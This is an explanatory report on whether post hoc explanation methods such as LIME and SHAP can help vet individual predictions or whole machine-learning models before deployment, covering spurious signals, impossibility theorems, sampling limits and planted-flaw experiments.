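# Whether post hoc explanations can support deployment decisions about machine-learning models

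## The two decisions and the explanations offered for them

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output. Either a separate method or the model itself produces it after training. It may be a list of the words that counted most towards calling an email spam, or a heat map over an X-ray. Researchers have claimed two uses for such explanations: checking whether a model produced one output for the right reasons, and judging whether the whole model is fit to deploy.

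Much of the work on these explanations concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a message, a photograph or a patient's record, to a category, usually with a probability attached. Developers train it on examples that already carry the right category, called the label, rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Developers keep some examples out of training as a held-out test set, then count how many of these the trained model gets right. A high score is good evidence that the model learned something more general than the training examples.

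Held-out accuracy is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in use, because the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its faults. A well-known case involves 20 newsgroups, a set of old internet discussion posts that researchers long used as a benchmark. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell its posts on Christianity from its posts on atheism, and the classifier got 94% of the held-out posts right. But the word "Posting", part of the email header, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belong to the atheism group. According to *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), a companion article by the same researchers, the word also appears in almost 20% of the test posts, but only twice under Christianity. A model can therefore score well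 on both sets by relying on headers. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier got 57.3% right, where random guessing would get 50%.

"Posting" is a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The web pages served as an external test, which measures performance on data from a source not used to develop the model.

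Newer models have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a corpus of about 45,000 real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98. Every real article came from a single news agency, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fakes. When Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The agency's house style remained throughout the text. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9993 within the corpus. Verma then tested three of the trained models on LIAR, an independent collection of political claims. They ranked true and false claims barely better than chance, scoring 0.54 to 0.57 where guessing would score 0.5.

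In symbols, what a deployer cares about is the error rate of the model $f$ on documents $d$ with true labels $y$ as they occur in use:

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \Pr_{(d,y)\sim P_{\text{dep}}}\left[f(d)\neq y\right]$$

A held-out test set estimates the same quantity under $P_{\text{bench}}$, the distribution the corpus came from. The two values agree only when the distributions are close, and Verma points out that a bigger model or more data of the same kind won't bring them closer.

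### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues, who offered explanations as a remedy, first distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. This report calls the two decisions prediction vetting and model vetting.

Their example of prediction vetting is a doctor using a model that outputs "flu" for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares this list with their medical knowledge and accepts or rejects the output. In model vetting, the decision is more likely to fall to an engineer about to put a system into production. The doctor decides separately for each patient without yet knowing the right answer, whereas the engineer decides once and can check as many labelled cases as time allows. Any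 mistake the engineer makes affects every patient the system handles.

Evidence that is useful for one of these decisions may be of little use for the other. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) limits its mostly negative argument about explanations to people deciding single cases, and allows that a faithful account of how a model works might still help someone debug it or judge whether it will generalise.

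The case for using explanations to vet models is that they might reveal flaws that ordinary testing misses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that two models can behave identically even though one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. No score computed from their outputs will distinguish them. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that reviewers also often have only the finished model and a held-out set, with no access to the training process. If the held-out set contains the accidental correlation that a shortcut relies on, testing won't reveal the shortcut before deployment. An explanation might. Lee and colleagues add that this would count as evaluation only if the explanation's claims were falsifiable, reproducible in other runs, and predictive of behaviour on new inputs.

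### How LIME explains one output

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, remains one of the most widely used. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025. LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. It only needs to send inputs to the model and read the outputs, without access to the model's internals. The procedure has four steps.

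1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph, and make many variations of it by deleting words or greying out patches at random.
2. Run the model on every variation and record each output.
3. Give each variation a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that lightly altered versions count for more.
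4. Fit a sparse linear model to the results: a weighted sum that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts are present, with only a few parts allowed a weight other than zero. Those weights are the explanation.

The formal version is an optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, and $g$ a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. For linear explanations the loss is

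$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is a variation, $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros recording which parts it keeps, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls away. For texts, $\Omega$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, so it acts as a hard limit on length. Solving this exactly is intractable. LIME instead picks $K$ parts with Lasso, a standard technique for selecting a few useful variables, and then sets their weights by least squares.

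A small example makes this concrete. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* takes a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a spam filter rates 0.99 likely to be spam. Five of the variations look like this, with the closeness weight simplified to the share of words kept:

| Variation | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
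| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

If the explanation may use only one word, it is "channel!", with a weight of 0.82. The formula 0.17 + 0.82 × (1 if "channel!" is present, 0 if not) reproduces all five outputs, for a weighted loss of zero, whereas the lowest loss with any other single word is about 0.28. In a legitimate comment from the same chapter, "PSY is a good guy", every word listed has a weight of zero because deleting any word doesn't change the filter's output.

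A reader can check weights like these with an intervention test, which means changing a feature and watching the output. This is a more direct check than judging whether the weights look sensible. In *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by one of the method's inventors, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME assigns 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both words from the post's header. Deleting the two words should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's actual output is close to that.

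Several choices in the method are arbitrary. For tabular data, the standard software sets the width $\sigma$ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good way to find the right width, and shows a case in which changing it reverses the sign of a feature's effect. Repeating the random sampling can also change the result. Knab and colleagues list this instability among five groups of known problems, and most of the variants they survey are attempts to fix one of these problems.

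### Choosing which cases to explain

Each explanation covers one output and its close neighbours. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the symptoms behind one flu diagnosis probably don't describe what the model does with every patient. For vetting models, they added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a handful of explained cases for a person to read.

It begins by running LIME on a pool of inputs and putting the results in a table $W$, with one row per input and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of input $i$. Each word then gets an overall importance, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. A word with weight 1 in four explanations scores 2, and a word with weight 1 in a single explanation scores 1. If the reviewer has time for $B$ cases, the procedure looks for the set $V$ of that size with the greatest coverage:

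$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

Each word counts once, however many of the chosen cases display it, so a case that only repeats words already shown adds nothing to coverage. In the paper's toy table of five documents and five words, the second document displays two words, the third adds none, and the fifth adds words that the reader has not yet seen. The second and fifth together cover everything except one minor word. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but repeatedly adding the case that raises coverage most guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee relies on coverage having diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. In the paper's own small trials with people, this selection method outperformed random selection.

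The formula also gives a feature more importance the more it is used across the pool, so a word that matters in 400 explanations scores twenty times as high as a word that matters equally in only one. A reviewer is therefore likely to miss a rare but dangerous dependence, because it is shown late, perhaps after the reviewer's budget has run out. A feature that never occurs in the pool cannot be shown.

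### Other kinds of explanation

LIME is one of many explanation methods. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change with a tiny change to each pixel and display the result as a heat map, often called a saliency map. SHAP, the other widely used attribution method, divides a model's output among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Concept scores use ideas such as "striped" instead of pixels. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which an analyst finds the direction inside the network that corresponds to the concept and measures how the score for a category changes along it.

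Some methods explain an output without scoring the input's features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes influence functions, which trace an output back to training examples by estimating what would have happened if an example had counted for more or been absent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. For a refused loan, that might be a slightly higher income. Written reasons, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) treats as a separate family, include the step-by-step "chain of thought" that a language model produces on the way to an answer. The model that produced an output often writes the reasons for it too.

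### What each decision takes for granted

Whatever its form, an explanation helps with prediction vetting only if three things hold:

1. The explanation is faithful: it correctly reports what the model's output depended on.
2. The reason it reports is legitimate, meaning that it has a real connection to the task.
3. A legitimate reason makes the output likelier to be correct.

Model vetting also needs faithful explanations and a way to tell good reasons from bad. It adds three further claims:

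4. The cases that the reviewer inspects represent the cases that the model will meet in deployment.
5. If the model has a flaw, the flaw shows in the explanations of those cases.
6. The reviewer recognises the flaw and acts on it.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which means only that an explanation looks reasonable to a person. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, warn that this confusion can lead a clinician to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, or a developer to "fix" something that didn't cause the error. They also show that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure tests whether the model's output stays the same when only the words named in the explanation are kept. Another tests whether the output changes when those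 words are deleted. Suppose a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for the model to output "negative". An explanation that names only "dreadful" scores perfectly on the first measure and fails the second. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore state which test it passed.

An explanation can show which features a model relied on, but people have to judge whether relying on them is legitimate. Oh and Jin (2026) make this point about scientific discovery in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, and it also applies to both decisions here. A heat map marks a lung opacity and a lettered marker at the edge of an X-ray in the same way. Recognising that only the opacity is related to disease requires knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from. The doctor with the flu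 patient has that kind of knowledge, but a reviewer working in an unfamiliar field may not.

A good reason does not guarantee a correct answer, as an example in the original LIME paper shows. Google's Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME traced the label to the fretboard, which both instruments have. Ribeiro and colleagues took this as grounds for more trust in the network, since it was behaving reasonably. That is a fair reading for model vetting, but the explanation would mislead someone vetting the prediction, because it gives a sensible reason for a wrong label. The newsgroup classifier is the reverse case, since it labelled a post correctly but for a bad reason, the words in the header.

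A good reason might still make an answer more likely to be correct. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) reports that answers were correct much more often when the written explanation was factually correct than when it was false. On one question-answering dataset, judging each answer right or wrong by whether its explanation was factual gave the correct verdict 80% of the time. However, these results come from 2022 language models, and an explanation can be factually correct without reporting what the output depended on.

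Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal decision-maker who already has a model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two. Any benefit must come from helping a real, imperfect person get more out of the input. They also measured how much each of several explanations revealed on its own about a diagnosis from chest X-ray records. LIME and SHAP scores revealed less than a similar past case, and all the explanations revealed far less than the records did. The proof assumes that the decision-maker already knows how the model's outputs relate to the truth. A person vetting a model is still trying to find that out, so the result applies mainly to single predictions.

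Fok and Weld describe a way to check a prediction without relying on any of the three claims behind prediction vetting. If a model outputs "this maze has a way through" and highlights a path, anyone can check the answer by tracing the path, whether or not the model found its answer that way. But few of the tasks for which people want explanations allow this kind of check. A list of influential symptoms, for example, gives a doctor no comparable way to check a model's prediction.

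The strongest case for using explanations to vet models is where testing cannot help. Oh and Jin imagine a model that relies on how a patient lies on the table instead of on signs of the disease. In their example, sick and healthy patients lie differently at every hospital anyone can test. A second model that relied on the disease itself would make identical predictions on all the available data, so test scores could not distinguish the two. A faithful explanation could distinguish them, provided that the reviewer knew posture was irrelevant.

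That depends on the flaw being one the explanation can display. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to no particular patch. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) arranged breast MRI data so that, in both the training and validation sets, every image with a tumour came from a scanner of one magnetic strength and every image without a tumour came from a stronger one. Two networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation images, but 52% and 55% on test images without that link. Scanner strength also affects the whole image, so there is no particular region for a heat map to highlight. Short word lists can also miss most of what a model uses. When Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words from the news corpus, the classifier still scored 0.926, so a list of ten words would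 have shown the reviewer very little of what the classifier was using.

A flaw is easy to recognise when it is a patient's ID number at the top of a list of symptoms, as in one of the LIME paper's examples. It is much harder to recognise with the MRI scans, because people cannot tell images from the two scanners apart by eye. A reviewer who recognises a flaw may also have to act more than once. After Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers from the newsgroup posts, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

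## Mathematical limits on what feature scores show

A reviewer usually reads feature scores to draw a conclusion about a model's behaviour, for example that a slightly higher blood pressure would have raised a patient's risk estimate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, can be no better than guesswork for this purpose. The proof also covers any other method that satisfies completeness and linearity.

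### Completeness and linearity

Both methods compare the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image or a set of ordinary records. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

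Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $d$ is the number of features, and $\mu$ is the baseline distribution, which may be a single point. If a model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for one loan applicant and 0.10 for the average applicant, the scores divide the difference of 0.20 among the applicant's features.

Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two parts, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two parts. A part that depends on only one feature counts only towards that feature's score.

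Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the slope along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients is complete because integrating a slope gives back the total change. SHAP is complete because it reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the average output, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

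With only one feature, these methods all give the same score, because completeness determines it. For a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, that score is $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the model's outputs between 0 and 1.

### One feature, four models

Suppose a feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Model A's output rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The feature's score is 0.7, yet small changes around the input don't affect the output. Model B's output starts at 0.9, falls to 0.5 when the feature reaches 0.8, and climbs back to 0.9 at 1. The feature's score is 0, although the slope at the input is 2. In the Integrated Gradients calculation for B, the fall contributes −0.4 and the rise contributes +0.4, so they cancel.

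A reviewer who treats a high score as a sign of sensitivity is therefore wrong about both models. Reversing the rule would work for these two models but fail on models C and D below.

| Model | Output as the feature goes from 0 to 1 | Score | Effect of lowering the feature from 1 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0.2 to 0.9 by 0.5, then flat | 0.7 | None |
| B | Falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at 0.8, then climbs to 0.9 | 0 | Output falls by 0.1 |
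| C | Flat at 0.9 | 0 | None |
| D | Rises from 0.2 to 0.5 at 0.8, then climbs to 0.9 | 0.7 | Output falls by 0.1 |

All four models give the same output for the input itself, 0.9, so knowing the output as well as the score doesn't help.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reviewer's problem as a hypothesis test. The reviewer wants to know whether a model has some behaviour near the input $x$, such as responding to small changes in one feature. Call the models that have the behaviour $\mathcal{F}_1$ and those that lack it $\mathcal{F}_0$. The reviewer's rule $h$ takes the scores and returns a probability of flagging the model. Sensitivity and specificity then measure how well the rule does on the least favourable model of each kind:

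$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1} h\left(\Phi(f,x)\right), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\left[1 - h\left(\Phi(f,x)\right)\right]$$

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the scores and flags 30% of models at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and any other rate of random flagging also gives two numbers that add up to 1. The main theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat this:

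$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

The proof builds models that behave identically near the input but have different scores. It starts with any model $g$ and, for each feature $j$, adds a correction $c_j$ that depends only on that feature. The correction is zero near the input, so the new model is identical to $g$ there, but it can take any size further away. By linearity and completeness, the correction changes the score of feature $j$ by $0 - \mathbb{E}[c_j(X_j)]$, which can be made any number by choosing $c_j$. In the table, model D is model B plus a correction that is −0.7 at 0 and shrinks to zero by 0.8.

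Therefore, for any local behaviour and any set of scores, some model has both. This means two models can have identical scores even though only one has the behaviour. The rule receives the same scores for both models, so it flags both with the same probability $p$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

This argument requires the baseline to extend beyond the neighbourhood that the reviewer is asking about, because the correction has to be made outside that neighbourhood. It also requires a class of possible models broad enough to include the corrected ones, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to the search for spurious signals and to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better outcome.

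### Beyond the worst case

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the least favourable models, which people might never train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this concern with an average-case result. When they draw models at random from a simple class of polynomials, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, meaning that it is positive where raising the feature would lower the output, or the reverse. Their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero.

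The rate depends heavily on the class of models. One example is the class $f(t) = at + bt^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 again, the score is $a+b$ and the slope at the input is $a+2b$. These have opposite signs in only about 10% of draws. So a score can be informative about direction on average without guaranteeing the direction in any particular case.

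Real networks could still be better or worse behaved than random polynomials. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* compared the behavior inferred from feature scores with how trained networks behaved near the inputs, using eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as random guessing. The networks date from 2024 or earlier, but there is no reason to expect larger ones to be exempt from the theorem, because they can represent more functions.

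Plain gradients do better on some questions. They are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the table they give the right answer for all four models, with a slope of 0 for A and C and 2 for B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gets the direction right for small enough changes. How small depends on the model, because the proof uses a separate neighbourhood for each one. A reviewer who wants to know the effect of a fixed change, such as 5 points of blood pressure, can't tell from the gradient whether that change is small enough.

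LIME is also not complete in general, because its simplified model need not match the original exactly. This theorem therefore does not cover LIME either, though some of the later ones do.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that a reviewer state the question exactly, then test it directly on the model. If the question is whether small changes to a feature affect the output, the reviewer can make many such changes, run the model on each altered input, and count how often the output changes. This repeats an intervention test across a neighbourhood of inputs, and unlike a feature score, it becomes more accurate with more runs.

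The drawback of direct testing is the number of model runs it requires. Checking ten pixels took about 20,000 runs, so checking all of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph at the same rate would take about 100 million. Direct testing is practical when the reviewer already suspects a few features, but much less so when the reviewer doesn't know which ones to check. Scores may still be useful for choosing those features, provided that the reviewer then tests them directly.

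Part of the problem is that feature scores don't measure what reviewers usually want to know. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe explanations as summary statistics of complicated functions, which people need to interpret as carefully as any other statistic. In the one-feature case, however, the score is exactly the effect of replacing the input with the baseline. If the feature is a hospital tag and the baseline is an X-ray without one, that effect is what a reviewer wants to know.

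This reading fails when features interact. In the film review where either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for the output "negative", SHAP gives each word half the credit, a score of 0.5, relative to a review with neither word. Deleting only one of them leaves the output unchanged, so the score does not show the effect of deletion, even though it is a correct Shapley value.

### What the reviewer already knows about the model

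The theorem applies to rich classes of models, so it matters how much a reviewer can rule out beforehand. Günther, Szabados and colleagues studied this for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with the set of all functions the model might be, given the reviewer's background knowledge. Learning the output for one input narrows that set, and learning the explanation narrows it again. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs that the first output alone would have allowed.

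This requirement is weak, since an explanation meets it even if it only restricts the model in a tiny region around the input. Several popular methods still fail to meet it when the model may be arbitrarily complex. The results below include counterfactuals and anchors as well as gradients and SHAP. Anchors are if-then rules with a stated precision, such as "97% of applicants with income above 50,000 get this output".

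| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions whose slope is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees up to a known depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
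| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, if the example is merely some input with a different output | Trees up to a known depth, or any tree if no closer input gets a different output |

The gradient result applies even to functions only slightly more complex than a straight line. The output and gradient at one point completely determine a straight line, but if the line has wiggles too small to see on a graph, the gradient at a point may reflect only the wiggle there. The last row matters in practice because software usually finds counterfactuals by approximate search, which may miss closer ones.

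Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). A complex enough function can be changed in a very small region to satisfy each explanation and still do anything elsewhere. The proof only covers behaviours that the explanations exclude with certainty, and leaves open whether many explanations could make some behaviours improbable. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging, but object to relying on them where the stakes are high and the recipient knows nothing about the model's complexity.

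### Zero scores for features the model uses

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can influence a model even if its SHAP scores are near zero for every possible real input. A reviewer vetting a model therefore cannot conclude from near-zero scores alone that the model ignores a feature. SHAP simulates a missing feature by filling in values from other records, which creates combinations that never occur in the data. When the scores are calculated, the model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel out its behaviour on the real ones.

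Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but four records are enough to show the effect. Suppose two features take only the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally often. A model outputs the first feature when the second is 0, and −3 times the first feature otherwise. On all four real records, the output equals the first feature.

For the record (1, 0), SHAP averages over two orders. If it reveals the first feature before the second, the average output goes from 0 to −1, because half of the filled-in values for the second feature are 0 and give an output of 1, while the other half give −3. If it reveals the first feature after the second, the output goes from 0 to 1. The average of −1 and 1 is zero, so the first feature scores zero and, by completeness, the second feature's score equals the whole output. The same happens for (−1, 0), and both features score zero on the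 other two records. A reviewer would conclude from these scores that the model ignores the first feature, which is the only one it needs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that the unusual combinations appear among the explained cases. In the four-record example, the shuffled data include (1, 1), where the first feature scores −2. They prove that if a feature's score is zero on every combination that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on the feature. An approximate version of this result holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP scores. If a feature's average score on shuffled data is small, dropping the feature would have little effect on the model's outputs.

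A score near zero after shuffling a feature's values is evidence that the feature is unimportant. A large score is harder to interpret because it may come entirely from combinations of feature values that no patient or applicant will ever have.

### High scores for harmless features

Reviewers can also find flaws that aren't there. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the level typical for the patient's age. Age then helps the model even though age alone doesn't predict the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

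In the simplest version, a measurement $X_1 = Y - X_2$ combines the target $Y$ with an unrelated nuisance variable $X_2$. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly and gives both inputs equal weight. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that assign importance to $X_2$.

These scores may be perfectly faithful, because editing the recorded value of $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed does change the output. But a reviewer who sees "age" high on the list would be wrong to conclude that the model has learned a spurious signal or discriminates against older patients. Unlike a spurious signal, a suppressor does not predict the label. A reviewer can't tell the two apart from the scores, or from an intervention test that edits one entry at a time, and has to examine the data instead.

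### Scores that change after retraining

Developers often retrain a model before or after release, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of features may not hold after retraining. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely mainly on either one. No ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same across retrainings, and order every pair of features. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They call a ranking "complete" if it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to whether scores add up to the model's output.

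Suppose a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features are then reported as tied.

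That remedy suits a scientist who wants to know what the data supports, but it is less useful to a deployer, who releases only one model. That model may rely almost entirely on income even if the average of 25 models shows a tie. A reviewer vetting a model should use that model's own scores and compute them again after each retraining.

### From single cases to the whole model

Suppose now that the scores are faithful and the reviewer would recognise a flaw on sight. The reviewer still reads only some of the cases. If the flaw shows in a share $q$ of all explanations and the reviewer draws $B$ cases at random, the chance of missing it every time is

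$$\Pr(\text{no explanation shows the flaw}) = (1-q)^B$$

If a flaw shows in 1% of cases, a reviewer who reads explanations for 100 randomly chosen cases will miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer needs $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.99)$ cases, or about 300.

| Share of cases that show the flaw | Chance that 10 explanations all miss it | Chance that 100 all miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
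|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

Reading a handful of explanations can reveal a flaw that affects a large share of cases, but it provides almost no evidence about rare flaws. A flaw that appears in 0.1% of cases would still affect about 1,000 in every million patients.

Surgeons use the same arithmetic for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give a shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After $n$ operations without the complication, where $n$ is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$. So a reviewer who reads 300 randomly sampled explanations and finds nothing wrong can put the upper limit for the rate of faulty explanations at about 1%.

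The limit applies to the share of explanations in which the reviewer would notice the flaw, which may be smaller than the share of cases the flaw affects. If the reviewer overlooks it half the time, a flaw that shows in 1% of cases takes about 600 explanations to find instead of 300. In the four-record example, the explanations never show that the model uses the first feature, so no number of them would reveal it. The limit also applies only to the pool the cases came from, so a limit calculated from one hospital's cases does not show how often the flaw would appear at another.

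The calculation requires random sampling. Submodular pick provides no such limit because it selects cases based on their explanations, aiming to cover a variety of features. In a pool of 100,000 explanations where 1,000 show the flaw, it may put one of those 1,000 among its first five selections if the flawed feature has large weights, whereas five random draws would include one only 5% of the time. If the weights are small, it may leave all 1,000 out of a list of 100, whereas 100 random draws would include at least one 63% of the time. The reviewer can't tell which situation applies without already knowing about the flaw. Because the selection isn't random, finding the flaw in three of ten selected cases also doesn't mean that it affects 30% of the pool.

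Selecting for coverage may well be the better way to look for a flaw, and a reviewer can combine it with random sampling as long as the counts stay separate. With time for 100 explanations, the reviewer might select 50 for coverage and draw 50 at random. If all 100 look clean, only the random 50 support an estimate, with an upper limit of about 6%.

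## Tests of explanation methods on models with a planted flaw

The impossibility theorems prove that feature scores can mislead, but not how often this happens with the flaws that worry reviewers, such as a network that relies on the hospital tag in an X-ray instead of the bone. To study this, researchers plant a flaw by adding a spurious signal to one class of training examples. They train a model, confirm that it depends on the signal, and then check whether an explanation method reveals the dependence. Because they know the flaw, they can test the method without judging whether its explanations look sensible.

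*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for text, in which researchers plant particular words as shortcuts and check whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. Asking people to mark the important words would not show which words the model uses, because it may reach the right answer from quite different ones. Researchers who plant the flaw also know which feature is spurious, which Oh and Jin argue no explanation can establish by itself.

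### The tag, the stripe and the blur

The standard version of the experiment comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

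A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with an intervention test. They took images without the signal that the model $f$ did not assign to the target class $j$, added the signal $c$, and counted how often the output switched to $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\left[\,f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\,\right]$$

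They called this the spurious score. A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, meaning that pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays of older children and infants would change the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for more than 85 of them. A model counted as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model in three ways.

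| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The flawed model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal |
| Cause for concern | The flawed and the clean model's explanations of an image without the signal | The reviewer gets no warning |
| False alarm | The flawed and the clean model's explanations of an image with the signal | The clean model looks flawed |

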